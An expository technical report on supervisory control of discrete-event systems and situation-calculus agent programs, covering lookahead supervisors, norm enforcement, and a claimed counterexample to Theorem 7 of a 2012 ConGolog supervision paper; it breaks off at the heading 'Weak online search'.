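Moulton and colleagues calculated the lookahead windows that an optimistic and a conservative supervisor would need for their airfield. They first found that no supervisor could meet the specification, because neighbouring controllers could send one aircraft after another through the same corner until two had to share a section. They therefore limited how closely aircraft could follow one another and allowed no more than five at a time. The revised model had about ten million states, and an optimistic supervisor needed a window of 29 steps. A conservative supervisor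 had no resting points, since another aircraft could always be announced before the airspace was empty. After they counted every safe arrangement of aircraft as final, it needed a window of 33 steps.

Such windows can take more computation than they save. If only two actions were possible at each step, a 29-step tree would have more than 500 million branches, about fifty times the number of states in the model.

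### When no finite window is enough

Suppose the canal has a basin between the first and second gates where the boat can circle as often as it likes, and that the tide is still a danger beyond the third gate. However far ahead an optimistic keeper looks, she finds a branch in which the boat enters the basin and circles until the window ends. She treats that branch as a complete run and opens the first gate. With a window of three steps or more, she then keeps the second gate closed because of the tide but lets the boat keep circling. The boat never moors, but the calculation reports no run-time error.

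A conservative keeper has difficulty when uncontrollable actions can repeat without limit. Suppose there is no tide, but any number of other ships may pass before the boat moors, and each one counts as a step. Every window then has a branch that consists of passing ships up to the edge. The keeper cannot prevent that branch, so she never opens the first gate.

The conditions on window length are sufficient but not necessary, so they give no answer in these two examples, where there is no longest stretch. Moulton and colleagues conclude that in such cases no supervisor with that attitude can match the maximally permissive one, but a canal with a basin and no tide or passing ships is a counterexample. The boat may circle for any length of time before it moors, so there is no longest stretch. Yet a conservative keeper who looks five steps ahead can always see a way to the harbour, and she makes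 the right decision every time.

### Recognising states that the search has already seen

A fixed window often makes the supervisor look further ahead than necessary. According to Moulton and colleagues, Chung, Lafortune and Lin later let the search stop as soon as the decision was clear. They also labeled undecided branches separately, ranking them above failure but below success. In their simulations, the supervisor expanded much less of the tree.

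*Variable lookahead supervisory control with state information* (Hadj-Alouane, Lafortune and Lin, 1994) improved the search further by giving the supervisor access to the agent's current state. A tree treats two sequences of actions as separate branches even if they lead to the same state and therefore have the same possible continuations. With state information, the supervisor can analyse that state once and reuse the result.

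To decide whether to permit an action, the online method explores the model forward from the state the action leads to. It then alternates the offline method's two removal steps on the explored part only, and marks the removed states as bad.

In the canal with a basin and a tide, circling brings the boat back to the same state, so it adds no new states to the search. The keeper finds that every way out of the basin leads to the tide, marks the basin as bad and keeps the first gate shut. If the model has finitely many states and the search has no depth limit, the supervisor makes the same decisions as the maximally permissive one. But the supervisor needs access to the part of the model it searches, so the method can't help if nobody knows what lies beyond the next few steps.

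In the worst case, the computation time grows with the square of the number of states the search expands. Hadj-Alouane and colleagues proved that it grows only in proportion to that number if the languages involved are free of livelock. They also gave new bounds on the window length that guarantees optimal decisions when the search has a depth limit. The search may still have to expand the whole model, and then deciding online saves nothing on that decision. The supervisor can reuse the results later, though.

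### Agents that may get stuck on their own

The 1992 method assumes that the agent is nonblocking even without supervision, and that the desired language *K* is closed relative to *L*ₘ. Kumar and colleagues object that nobody can check these assumptions without the complete model, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The optimistic attitude has a similar problem. To tell whether a branch at the edge of the window is still within the specification, the supervisor must know whether some acceptable complete run continues it, and that run may end outside the window.

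Closure can fail in ordinary cases. In an example that Kumar and colleagues take from Ramadge and Wonham, one machine puts parts into a buffer and a second takes them out. Each machine has finished its task when it is idle, but the designer also wants the buffer to be empty at the end. When the first machine has delivered a part and the second hasn't yet taken it, both machines are idle and the agent has completed a run, but the designer doesn't accept the run as complete because the buffer still holds a part.

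Kumar and colleagues' supervisor treats every sequence of actions as possible beyond the window. If the specification includes a requirement to finish, the supervisor counts only complete runs that end within the window. It needs the agent's next *N* steps and a test for whether a run is complete and acceptable. It then computes the largest language that is both controllable and relatively closed. If there is no starting error, the supervision is nonblocking, even if the agent alone would not be.

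With the same window, Kumar and colleagues' supervisor allows at least as much as the conservative one. But when the agent must finish its task, their supervisor allows no more than a conservative supervisor that looks one step further. For example, if a task takes ten steps and all its actions are controllable, a window of ten steps is enough for their supervisor to let the agent begin, while the conservative supervisor needs eleven.

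Kumar and colleagues applied the method to a database with two transactions. The first writes a data item and commits, which makes its result final. The second reads the same item, writes it and commits. The supervisor may interleave their operations only if the result is serializable, meaning that the conflicting operations are consistent with running the transactions one after the other. All the operations are controllable. The window length has a large effect:

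| Steps of lookahead | What the supervisor allows |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Nothing, because neither transaction can commit within the window |
| 2 | Only the first transaction |
| 3 | Both transactions, but the second cannot start while the first is halfway |
| 4 | Every complete, serializable order |

With two steps of lookahead, the supervisor is nonblocking but never lets the second transaction start. It stops in a state that counts as complete, with no transaction left unfinished.

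Kumar and colleagues add that allowing a little blocking is sometimes better. A database can undo the latest operations of a blocked transaction and try again. If this uses few resources and is seldom necessary, a supervisor that forbids less may let more work get done.

### When the supervisor cannot see every action

All these methods assume that the supervisor observes every action. In practice, a sensor may be missing, or part of the agent's activity may be internal. The supervisor then has to make the same decision after any two runs that look the same to it, and that decision applies until the next action it can observe.

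A supervisor that can't observe every action it can forbid may not have a unique best solution. Suppose two clerks each have their own door to a strongroom that may hold only one person. A guard who can see them unlocks both doors and locks one when somebody enters through the other. A guard who sees nothing has to keep one door locked from the start, and she may choose either. Each choice is maximal, since she can't safely permit anything more, but neither allows everything the other does. Allowing what both choices allow would mean unlocking both doors. *Centralized and Distributed Algorithms for On-Line Synthesis of Maximal Control Policies* (Ben Hadj-Alouane, Lafortune and Lin, 1996) points out that the union of two solutions may not be a solution. A unique best solution does exist if the supervisor can observe all the actions it can forbid.

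In an earlier online method by Heymann and Lin, the supervisor forbids an action if the full-observation supervisor would forbid it in any state the agent might have reached unseen. The guard would lock the second door because the first clerk may already be inside, and the first door because the second clerk may be inside, so nobody could get in. The method is too cautious because it accounts for states that its own decision makes unreachable.

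Ben Hadj-Alouane and colleagues avoid this by building each decision one action at a time. Their supervisor tracks every state the agent could be in. It first permits only the uncontrollable actions, then considers the controllable ones in order of priority. It permits each one if the agent still could not reach a bad state before the supervisor decides again. A guard who gives priority to the first clerk unlocks the first door, then leaves the second locked because unlocking it too would be unsafe. If she gave priority to the second clerk, she would unlock only the second door.

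This procedure always produces a maximal solution if any solution exists. If there are several maximal solutions, the designer can choose among them by changing the priorities, even during execution. With |*X*| states, |Σ| actions and |Σ_c| controllable actions, each decision takes O(max(|*X*||Σ_c|², |*X*||Σ|)) time. An offline method generally has to build an observer first, which tracks every set of states the agent might be in, and the number of these sets can grow exponentially with |*X*|.

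However, the procedure handles only specifications that contain all their own prefixes, so it guarantees safety but not the ability to finish. In *A General Approach for Synthesis of Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, Yin and Lafortune describe a structure that contains every safe supervisor under partial observation, from which a designer can select a maximal one. Their approach also does not address blocking. They report that Yoo and Lafortune's 2006 algorithm finds a nonblocking supervisor but does not guarantee that it is maximal.

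### Enforcing norms in multi-agent systems

Researchers on multi-agent systems study a similar problem called norm enforcement. A norm describes how a group of agents ought to behave. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) considers systems that run forever and writes each norm as a formula of linear temporal logic, which expresses conditions such as "always *p*" or "eventually *p*". A guard sees the history so far and decides which states may come next. It can block any transition, so there are no uncontrollable actions.

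A guard is deadlock-free if it always leaves at least one next state. It enforces a norm if it is deadlock-free and allows only runs that satisfy the norm. The enforcement is perfect if the guard allows all such runs.

The natural candidate is a guard that allows a next state whenever some continuation from there satisfies the norm. Alechina and colleagues call this the canonical guard. If it enforces the norm without deadlocking, no more permissive guard can do the same. If it does not enforce the norm, no guard can do so perfectly.

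The canonical guard can fail even with unlimited lookahead. In one example, an agent can stay in a first state or move to a second, where it remains forever, and the norm requires it to reach the second state eventually. After any finite wait, the agent could still move and satisfy the norm, so the canonical guard always lets it wait another step, and the agent may wait forever. A guard that makes the agent move at once enforces the norm, but it also forbids waiting before moving, which the norm allows. Perfect enforcement is impossible here because any guard that permits every finite wait also permits the infinite one.

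Alechina and colleagues found that guards can always enforce norms of this "eventually" kind, though not necessarily perfectly. With enough lookahead, the canonical guard perfectly enforces safety norms. If a safety norm depends only on which states the system visits, a one-step window is enough if the guard has a list of prohibited next states. The list may have to include states that look harmless. In another of their examples, a first state leads either to a safe loop or into a chain that can only end in a violation three steps later. The guard has to block the first state of the chain, so someone must work out beforehand where that state leads.

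Alechina and colleagues show that some other enforceable norms need a window at least as long as the longest path through the model that never repeats a state. In some models this path visits every state, so the guard may have to look through the entire system before permitting one step.

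## Search in agent programs and the supervisor of 2012

Control engineers usually describe an agent as an automaton, while researchers who program robots and software agents in logic write its behaviour as a program and leave some choices for the machine to make during execution. If the machine makes these choices one at a time, it can take a branch from which the program cannot finish. In the late 1990s these researchers added a construct called search, which permits a step only if the rest of the program can still finish. In 2012 De Giacomo and colleagues combined search with Ramadge and Wonham's theory to define a supervisor for agents with infinitely many states. They also gave an operator meant to compute the supervisor's decisions during execution. The definition is sound, but for some agents the operator permits a step that can lead to a dead end.

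### Programs that leave choices open

The underlying logic is the situation calculus, a language for describing worlds that change through actions. A situation is the sequence of actions performed since an initial situation *s*₀. The term do(*a*, *s*) denotes the situation that results from performing action *a* in situation *s*. For example, do(in, do(out, *s*₀)) is the situation in which the child has gone out and come back in. Facts that can change, such as whether the child is muddy, are called fluents. Axioms specify when each action is possible and which fluents it changes. Because the world may contain infinitely many objects, the situation calculus can describe agents that no finite automaton could represent.

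ConGolog is a programming language built on the situation calculus. Its simplest programs are single actions, and its constructs combine them into larger ones:

- δ₁; δ₂ performs δ₁ and then δ₂.
- δ₁ | δ₂ performs one of the two and leaves open which.
- δ* performs δ any number of times, including none.
- φ? lets the program continue only if the condition φ holds.
- πx.δ picks some object or action x and performs δ with it.

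The language also has conditionals, loops and concurrent programs. Two predicates define what a program can do. One holds if a single step of program δ in situation *s* can lead to situation *s*′ with program δ′ still to be performed. The other holds if δ may stop in *s*. A configuration is a program paired with a situation, and it is final if the program may stop in that situation. In the version of the language used in 2012, every step performs exactly one action, and a test takes no step of its own.

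The child's afternoon could be the program

sit | (out; (nil | muddy); in; sit),

where nil is the empty program. The child either sits down to dinner at once or goes out first, and may or may not get muddy before it comes in. After "out", the program that remains is (nil | muddy); in; sit. This configuration is not final, because the child still has to come in and sit down.

### Three sets of runs

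A supervisor that sees only actions cannot always tell what an agent's program has left to do. After action a, the program (a; b) | (a; c) has either b or c left, depending on which branch the agent took, while a; (b | c) always has the choice between b and c left. De Giacomo and colleagues consider only programs like the second, where the situation determines the remaining program, and call them situation-determined. The restriction is minor, since a programmer can make each choice a separate action. *Online and Hierarchical Agent Supervision* (Banihashemi, 2017) rewrites the first program this way, as (option1; a; b) | (option2; a; c).

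A run of a situation-determined program is simply a sequence of actions, so the program defines three languages. RR(δ) contains the partial runs of δ, CR(δ) the complete runs, and GR(δ) the good runs. They correspond to Ramadge and Wonham's *L*, *L*ₘ and pre(*L*ₘ), and a program is nonblocking if

RR(δ) = GR(δ).

Two programs with the same complete runs also have the same good runs, but one may have dead ends that the other lacks. Unlike the languages of the 1980s theory, these sets of runs may have an infinite alphabet, because using one object and using another are different actions.

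### Permitting only steps that can lead to the end

Suppose a robot has to pick up a box, check that it is red, and deliver it:

πx.(pick(x); Red(x)?; deliver(x)).

If the robot performs any action the program allows next, it may pick up a blue box. The test then fails, and the program cannot continue. Search, written Σ(δ), prevents this by permitting action *a* only if some sequence of further actions leads to a final configuration. It then applies the same check to the remaining program. The robot can therefore pick up only red boxes. The search has no depth limit, unlike the windows of Chung and colleagues.

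The papers on supervision cite different sources for the construct. De Giacomo and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski on monitoring the execution of robot programs. For the version in the related language IndiGolog, *Online Agent Supervision in the Situation Calculus* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance) cites a 1999 paper by De Giacomo and Levesque on an interpreter for programs with sensing.

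Search has three properties:

1. RR(Σ(δ)) = GR(Σ(δ)), so the program under search is nonblocking.
2. RR(Σ(δ)) = GR(δ), so search leaves exactly the good runs of the original program.
3. CR(Σ(δ)) = CR(δ), so no way of finishing is lost.

The first two properties require that δ have at least one complete run, a condition the 2012 paper omits. If δ has none, search allows no actions, and the empty run is a partial run but not a good one. Banihashemi includes the condition in the corresponding theorem about her own search construct.

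Search performs only one of the two removals used to compute a supervisor for a finite automaton. It deletes dead ends but does nothing about uncontrollable actions.

### Running the agent and the specification together

De Giacomo and colleagues write the specification as a program *S*, like the agent's program *B*. The program *B* & *S* performs an action only if both *B* and *S* can perform it, and its configuration is final only if both of theirs are. If the supervisor can forbid every action, *B* & *S* is the supervised agent, except that it may have dead ends. Search removes them, so the supervised agent is Σ(*B* & *S*).

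Because *S* has its own final configurations, the supervisor helps determine when the task is finished, which it could not do in Ramadge and Wonham's theory. The owner who wanted work cycles in pairs can write a specification that is final only after an even number of cycles. De Giacomo and colleagues note that designers may prefer to make every configuration of *S* final, which lets the agent decide when to stop.

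The main example is an agent with an infinite supply of objects. It repeatedly takes an object, uses it any number of times and discards it. If an object breaks during use, the agent must repair it. The specification says that an object may break at most once before the agent discards it. If the supervisor can prevent breakages, the agent uses each object freely, repairs it if it breaks, continues using it without a second breakage, and then discards it.

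Search also finds a solution for the child whose babysitter allows no mud indoors. Once the child is muddy, it can no longer come in, so search rules out the action "muddy" and keeps the run "out, in, sit". The supervised child would then always get its dinner, but this solution wrongly assumes that the babysitter can prevent the child from getting muddy.

### What it means for a specification to be controllable

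De Giacomo and colleagues separate the two kinds of action with a fluent A*u*(*a*, *s*), which holds if action *a* is uncontrollable in situation *s*. Whether the supervisor can forbid an action may therefore depend on what has happened so far, which the original theory did not allow. For instance, a babysitter might be able to keep the child clean while the garden is dry but not after rain.

A specification *S* is controllable with respect to *B* if the following holds for every run *r* and every action *x* that is uncontrollable after *r*:

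if *r* ∈ GR(*S*) and *rx* ∈ GR(*B*), then *rx* ∈ GR(*S*).

So if the specification can still finish after *r*, and the agent might next perform an uncontrollable action after which the agent itself can still finish, the specification must also be able to finish after that action.

This resembles Ramadge and Wonham's condition but is weaker. Their condition covers every uncontrollable action the agent can perform, whereas this one covers only those after which the agent's own program can still finish. Suppose that after action b an agent can either finish or suffer a breakdown, and that its program cannot continue after a breakdown. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor must forbid b to be nonblocking. Under the 2012 definition it may permit b, because "b, breakdown" is not a good run of the agent and so does not count. Banihashemi and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent will not perform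 actions that keep its own program from finishing. This is reasonable for software that searches before it acts, but less so for a breakdown, which nobody chooses. The guarantee that a supervised agent can always finish therefore depends on the agent's own program having no uncontrollable actions that lead to a dead end.

### Relaxing the rule or restricting the agent

When a specification is not controllable, the designer can give up part of the rule or part of the agent's freedom.

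The first choice is relaxed supervision. It removes all uncontrollable actions from the specification's program and runs the result alongside another program that lets any uncontrollable action happen at any time. The relaxed specification is controllable and keeps every complete run that *B* & *S* had, but it may add runs the designer wanted to exclude. In the example with the objects, if the supervisor cannot prevent breakages, relaxing the rule leaves nothing to enforce because the rule is only about breakages, and the agent behaves as it would without a supervisor.

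Under the second choice, the supervisor keeps the rule and forbids any action that might lead to a violation. An object that has been broken and repaired could break again at the next use, so the supervisor makes the agent discard it immediately after the repair. Until the first breakage, the agent may use the object any number of times.

De Giacomo and colleagues define the maximally permissive supervisor by this second approach. They consider all sets *E* of action sequences that satisfy two conditions:

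- every sequence in *E* is a complete run of *B* & *S*, and
- *E*, treated as a program that can perform any of its sequences, is controllable with respect to *B*.

The supervisor, written mps, is the union of all these sets. By Theorem 6, it always exists, is unique and controllable, and contains the complete runs allowed by any other controllable specification that respects *S*. As with finite automata, this holds because a union of controllable sets is controllable. Existence is trivial because the empty set satisfies both conditions.

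In the example with the objects, the supervisor can be written as a short program, even though the agent has infinitely many states. In general, though, there may be no ConGolog program that produces exactly the required runs. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore regard this definition as mainly mathematical, and they looked for a way to make the supervisor's decisions one at a time while the agent is running.

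### An operator that decides during execution

Their operator, written here as *B* &ᵤ *S*, is a stricter version of *B* & *S*. It permits action *a* if two conditions hold:

1. The remaining programs of *B* and *S* can both perform *a*.
2. If *a* is controllable, then for every sequence *z* of uncontrollable actions (including the empty one), if *a* followed by *z* is a good run of the remaining *B*, it is also a good run of the remaining *S*.

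The second condition applies only to controllable actions because the supervisor has to intervene before a sequence of uncontrollable actions begins. No controllable action would come before a sequence at the start of a program, so De Giacomo and colleagues assume that both programs begin with a controllable action. If they do not, the designer can add a dummy one to the start of each.

The operator does not look beyond the next controllable action, and so it can get stuck. De Giacomo and colleagues show this with the agent program

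A1 | (A2; A4; (A3 | U1)),

in which only U1 is uncontrollable. The specification requires A1 or A3 to happen eventually and U1 never to happen. At the start, the operator permits A1, which finishes the task. It also permits A2, because the agent's next action would be A4, which is controllable, and "A2, A4, A3" satisfies the specification. After A2, the operator examines A4. The uncontrollable U1 could follow, and the specification can't finish after that, so the operator refuses A4. The agent has no other action left and has not finished.

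Applying search to the operator's program solves this. Every continuation of A2 gets stuck, so Σ(*B* &ᵤ *S*) rules out A2 and leaves only A1. The maximally permissive supervisor does the same. The run "A2, A4, A3" is acceptable in itself, but nobody can prevent U1 from occurring instead of A3.

### A program on which Theorem 7 fails

According to Theorem 7 of the 2012 paper, the operator always has the same complete runs as the agent under the maximally permissive supervisor:

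CR(*B* &ᵤ *S*) = CR(*B* & mps).

This is true of the program with A1 and A2. It is false for the program

a; (d | u; c; (w | v)),

where u, w and v are uncontrollable, and the specification (πx.(x ≠ v)?; x)* forbids v and nothing else. Suppose, for example, that a seller accepts an order (a) and can ship the goods from stock (d). The stock may turn out to be missing (u). The seller can then reorder from a supplier (c), who delivers either on time (w) or late (v), and the rule is that no delivery may be late. Both programs can begin with a, which is controllable, as the theorem requires.

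The agent has three complete runs, and two of them respect the rule: "a, d" and "a, u, c, w". The maximally permissive supervisor is the union of all controllable sets made up of these two runs, so there are only four sets to check:

- The set that contains only "a, d" is not controllable. After a, the uncontrollable u can happen on a good run of the agent, but no run in the set begins with "a, u".
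- The set that contains only "a, u, c, w" is not controllable, because v can happen after "a, u, c".
- The set that contains both runs is not controllable, for the same reason.
- The empty set is controllable.

The maximally permissive supervisor therefore allows no complete run. A seller who must never deliver late or leave an order open should not accept the order, because the item may be out of stock and the supplier may be slow.

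The operator decides differently:

| Actions so far | Next action | Uncontrollable actions that could follow | Can the specification finish after them? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | a | u | yes | permits a |
| a | d | none | yes | permits d, and the task is finished |
| a | u | not examined, since u is uncontrollable | not examined | u can happen |
| a, u | c | w or v | after w, but not after v | refuses c |

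In the first row, "a, u" is a good run of the agent, because "c, w" can follow it. It is also a good run of the specification, since it contains no v so far and may stop at any time. The second condition is met, and the operator permits a. It then permits d, after which both programs are in final configurations. So "a, d" is a complete run of *B* &ᵤ *S*, although according to the theorem there is none.

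If the stock is missing, the seller can't complete an order it has accepted. Its only remaining action is to reorder, which the operator refuses because the delivery could be late.

Search corrected this mistake for A2, but it does not do so here. It permits a because "a, d" finishes the task. It then refuses u because u leaves no way to finish. But u is the discovery that the shelf is empty, which no supervisor can refuse.

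### Where the proof falls short

The theorem claims that the maximally permissive supervisor allows exactly the complete runs of the operator's program. Every complete run that the supervisor allows is a complete run of the program, but the converse is false. The operator is like the optimistic supervisor of Chung and colleagues, which never forbids too much but may let the agent enter a dead end.

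To prove the converse, De Giacomo and colleagues try to show that *B* &ᵤ *S* is itself controllable. They take a good run *r* of *B* &ᵤ *S* and an uncontrollable action *x* such that *rx* is a good run of *B*, and they must show that *rx* is also a good run of *B* &ᵤ *S*. The operator permitted the last controllable action in *r*, so every uncontrollable sequence that could follow that action on a good run of the agent is also good for the specification. It follows that *rx* is a good run of *S*, and the proof ends there. But the supervised agent may be unable to finish after a run that is good for the specification. In the seller's case, *r* is "a" and *x* is u. The specification can finish after "a, u", but the supervised seller cannot.

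*Agent Supervision in Situation-Determined ConGolog*, an earlier workshop paper by De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, contains the same operator and the same step, with "effective" in place of "controllable". Banihashemi restates the theorem without correcting it. She also proves a version for agents that learn facts while they act. In the last line of that proof she does conclude that *rx* is good for the supervised program, but the line before it establishes this only for the specification. Banihashemi and colleagues make the corresponding claim in their paper. None of these works mentions the problem, and the calculation for the seller is this report's own.

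The theorem does hold whenever no uncontrollable action can take the agent from a good run of the operator's program into one of that program's dead ends. The agent with A1 and A2 meets this condition because it can reach its dead end only through A2, which is controllable. Agents whose only requirement is safety also meet it. If every configuration of both programs is final, the operator's program has no dead ends, and looking ahead only to the next controllable action is enough. De Giacomo and colleagues discuss this case for agents that act boldly, without first searching for a way to finish.

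A natural repair is to change the second condition so that *a* followed by *z* must be a good run of *B* & *S*, not just of *S*. The babysitter's rule forbids only coming in muddy, so on its own it can finish after "out, muddy" by doing nothing more, and the operator as printed lets the child go out. The child and the rule together can't finish after "out, muddy", so the repaired operator keeps the child indoors.

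For the seller, the repaired operator still permits a, because after "a, u" the agent and the specification together can finish with "c, w". The operator does not account for the supervisor having to refuse c later. That refusal makes the state after u a dead end, so it is unsafe to permit a. The operator would have to carry each new refusal backwards until nothing changes, as the alternating removals for finite automata do.

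### What a computer can work out

Search and the operator are both definitions, and neither comes with a procedure that always gives an answer. With unlimited objects to use as memory, a ConGolog program can imitate any computer program. Deciding whether it can reach a final configuration is then as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in all cases. A machine may be able to confirm that a step is good by finding a way to finish after it, but if there is none, the machine may keep looking forever. The operator's second condition is even more demanding, because it covers every possible sequence of uncontrollable actions, and there may be infinitely many.

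De Giacomo and colleagues point out that a program has only finitely many configurations if the number of objects is finite. For this case, they propose using Fritz, Baier and McIlraith's translation from ConGolog into finite-state machines and back. The designer could translate the agent and the specification, compute the maximally permissive supervisor with the methods for finite automata, and translate the result back into a program. The methods would have to allow for actions that are controllable in some situations and not in others. To match the 2012 definition, the designer would also have to delete the agent's own dead ends before computing the supervisor. The resulting program would need no search during execution. The error in Theorem 7 does not affect this route, which computes the supervisor of Theorem 6 directly, without the operator.

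De Giacomo and colleagues left the details for future work. The number of configurations is finite but can grow exponentially with the number of objects.

Banihashemi and colleagues expect that a computer could construct supervisors for some agents with infinitely many objects, namely those with bounded action theories. In such a theory, the number of facts that hold at any one time stays below a fixed limit, although the objects involved may keep changing. A computer can verify temporal properties of these agents. The agent that uses and discards objects, as described, does not have a bounded theory, because infinitely many objects are available to it at once. In 2017 Banihashemi still listed practical tools, based on either finite automata or bounded theories, as future work.

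## Supervising an agent that learns facts while it acts

A program that books flights cannot know at the start whether a flight has a free seat. It has to ask the airline, and what it should do next depends on the answer. The 2012 account leaves out such cases because its agent learns nothing while it acts, so every decision uses the same description of the world. In 2016 Banihashemi and colleagues extended the account to agents that start with incomplete knowledge and learn more from sensors, from replies to their questions and from events around them.

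Incomplete knowledge changes what a supervisor should permit. Suppose the child has to cross either the front garden or the back garden to reach dinner at the neighbours', and exactly one of the two is wet. The rule is no mud at all, and nobody can prevent the possibility that the child gets muddy in the wet garden. If the babysitter knows which garden is wet, she should permit only the other one. If she does not know, she cannot safely permit either, and has to keep the child at home unless she can look out of the window first.

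### What counts as a possible step

Banihashemi and colleagues describe an agent by its program and a theory containing what the agent knows at the start. The theory may leave some facts open, so several possible worlds can fit it. The researchers also distinguish the agent's own actions from outside (exogenous) events, such as a sensor report or a customer's request. This distinction does not determine whether the supervisor can forbid an action.

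In the 2012 account, an action is possible or impossible in a given world. In an online execution, what can happen next depends on the agent's knowledge:

- The agent can perform one of its own actions only if its knowledge implies that the action is possible and also implies which program will remain afterwards.
- An outside event can occur if its occurrence, with a certain program remaining, is consistent with the agent's knowledge.
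- The agent has finished only if its knowledge implies that its program may stop.

The agent chooses its own actions, so it can be expected to know that they will work, but an outside event, such as a telephone ringing, can happen whether or not anybody knew that it would. The last condition matters when, for example, an agent's program is to post a letter and stop once the letter has arrived. Even if the letter arrives the next morning, the agent has not completed its run until it learns this, perhaps from a delivery receipt.

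After a run *r*, the agent's knowledge consists of

*D* ∪ *C* ∪ {every action in *r* was possible when it occurred},

where *D* is the theory it started with and *C* contains the axioms that define ConGolog. The last part is how the agent learns. If an event can occur only under certain conditions, its occurrence tells the agent that those conditions held. A child who gets muddy in the front garden learns that the front garden is the wet one, though too late to be of use.

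Sensors work in the same way. To find out whether a fact P holds, the agent performs a query, which is always possible, and one of two outside events follows:

query P; (report true | report false).

"Report true" is possible only if P holds, and "report false" only if it does not. Neither changes anything in the world. Suppose the agent should perform A if P holds and B otherwise:

query P; (report true | report false); ((P?; A) | (¬P?; B)).

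After the query, either report is consistent with what the agent knows. If "report true" occurs, P follows from the agent's knowledge, and A becomes a possible step. Without the query, neither A nor B would be possible, although in every world one of them is the right action.

### Knowing which program remains

The 2012 account requires the agent's program to be situation-determined, but an agent with incomplete knowledge needs more. Suppose a telephone call tells the agent nothing about P, and its program is

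(P?; call; A) | (¬P?; call; B).

In a world where P holds, A remains after the call, and in a world where it does not, B remains. The program is situation-determined in both. But an agent that doesn't know whether P holds can't tell after the call which program remains. Moving the tests solves this:

call; ((P?; A) | (¬P?; B)).

The program that remains after the call is now the same in every world. The agent still has to learn whether P holds before it can continue, but it knows how far through the program it is.

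An agent is online situation-determined if every sequence of actions it can perform online leads to a single configuration. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2016), in *Online Situation-Determined Agents and their Supervision*, prove that an agent has this property if it knows that its program is situation-determined and always knows which program remains after an outside event. They then assume that both the agent and the specification are online situation-determined.

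They also assume that the supervisor knows exactly what the agent knows, an assumption Banihashemi's thesis leaves for future work to relax. If an airline's reply reached the agent but not the supervisor, the supervisor might have to forbid a booking that the agent knows is harmless.

### One supervisor for all possible worlds

Banihashemi and colleagues show why the 2012 definition is not enough with the program

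(P?; ((A; (C | U)) | (B; D))) | (¬P?; ((A; D) | (B; (C | U)))),

in which only U is uncontrollable. The specification forbids U and allows everything else. The agent does not know whether P holds.

| | What can follow A | What can follow B | Run that the 2012 supervisor allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| P holds | C or U | D | B, D |
| P does not hold | D | C or U | A, D |

In each world, one of the two opening actions can lead to U, and the 2012 supervisor permits only the other. The definition therefore gives a different supervisor for each world. Nobody can use either, because a supervisor designed for P would permit B even if P does not hold, and U could then happen. Banihashemi and colleagues conclude that the supervisor should allow neither A nor B.

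Under the paper's own rules, though, the agent could not perform A or B anyway, because it does not know which program would remain. After A, for example, what remains is "C or U" in one world and D in the other. The two gardens present the same difficulty without this complication. The child can enter either garden, because the same program remains afterwards in both cases (perhaps get muddy, then go to dinner), so the supervisor has to forbid both.

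Next, Banihashemi and colleagues let the agent query P before it runs the same program. The supervisor then allows two complete runs:

- query P, report true, B, D
- query P, report false, A, D

Once the report arrives, the agent knows which program remains after A and after B, and the supervisor knows which of the two could lead to U. The agent can finish its program whichever report it receives. Banihashemi and colleagues compare the difference between the 2012 supervisor and the online one to that between a classical plan and a conditional plan in automated planning. A classical plan is one fixed sequence of actions, while a conditional plan includes sensing and branches on what the agent finds.

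The added query only provides information before the agent has to choose. It does not change the world or give the supervisor any power to stop U. A query after the choice would be useless, just as a babysitter can do nothing about the mud by looking out of the window once the child is already in the garden.

### Online controllability and the largest solution

The agent may also be unsure which of its actions the supervisor can forbid. Suppose the babysitter has a key but doesn't know whether it fits the garden door. If she relies on the key and it doesn't fit, she can't stop the child from going out. Banihashemi and colleagues therefore treat every action as uncontrollable unless the agent knows that it is controllable.

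Their definition otherwise resembles the one from 2012, with online runs in place of ordinary ones. A specification *S* is online controllable with respect to an agent *B* if the following holds for every run *r* and every action *x* that the agent does not know to be controllable after *r*:

if *r* ∈ GR(*S*) and *rx* ∈ GR(*B*), then *rx* ∈ GR(*S*).

In the gardens example, one specification allows only "front garden, dinner", so "front garden" is a good run of the specification. As far as the child knows, it could get muddy next and still go on to dinner, so "front garden, muddy" is a good run of the agent. The specification is not online controllable because "front garden, muddy" is not a good run of the specification. A specification that allows only the route through the back garden fails for the same reason. If the child first looks out of the window and sees that the back garden is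 wet, it knows it won't get muddy in the front garden, and the specification can keep the run through the front.

The online maximally permissive supervisor is again the union of all controllable sets of complete runs that respect the specification, now with online runs and online controllability. By Theorem 1, if the agent and the specification are both online situation-determined, this supervisor

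1. always exists and is unique,
2. is itself online situation-determined,
3. is online controllable with respect to the agent,
4. is maximally permissive, so it contains all the complete runs that the agent would have under any other online controllable specification that respects *S*, and
5. is nonblocking.

As with finite automata, a largest solution exists because the union of two online controllable sets of runs is also online controllable. This holds here because the supervisor sees every action and is uncertain only about facts, unlike the guard who could not see which clerk had entered the strongroom.

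Like the search construct of 2012, the fifth part fails if the supervisor allows no complete run. The program with P and no query is such a case. Banihashemi and colleagues give the empty run as the only complete run that its supervisor allows, but by their definition that run is not complete, because the agent has not finished its program.

### Supervised execution can still get stuck

Like the 2012 supervisor, the online supervisor is a possibly infinite set of runs, not a procedure. Banihashemi and colleagues therefore adapt the operator that allows or blocks one action at a time. Both versions of the operator block a controllable action if it could be followed by uncontrollable actions that are good for the agent but not for the specification. The online version also treats every action as uncontrollable unless the agent knows it is controllable.

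The operator still looks no further than the next controllable action, as their fourth example shows. The agent's program is

A | (B; C; (U1 | (U2; D))),

U1 and U2 are uncontrollable, and the specification forbids D. The agent can finish with A, with "B, C, U1" or with "B, C, U2, D", but the specification excludes the last sequence. Since nobody can choose whether U1 or U2 follows C, the maximally permissive supervisor also excludes "B, C, U1" and leaves only A.

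The operator permits A. It also permits B, because the next action is C, which is controllable, so no uncontrollable sequence can follow B directly. After B, the operator does not permit C, because U2 could come next and the agent could then finish only with the forbidden D. After one permitted action, the agent has no permitted action left.

This account of the example depends on counting only those runs of the specification that the agent can also perform, as Banihashemi and colleagues do when they list its complete runs. Without this restriction, the rule "anything but D" is satisfied after "B, C, U2" if nothing more happens. The operator as defined would then also permit C, and the agent would get stuck if U2 came next. The rest of this discussion keeps the restriction, so the operator blocks C.

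### Weak online search

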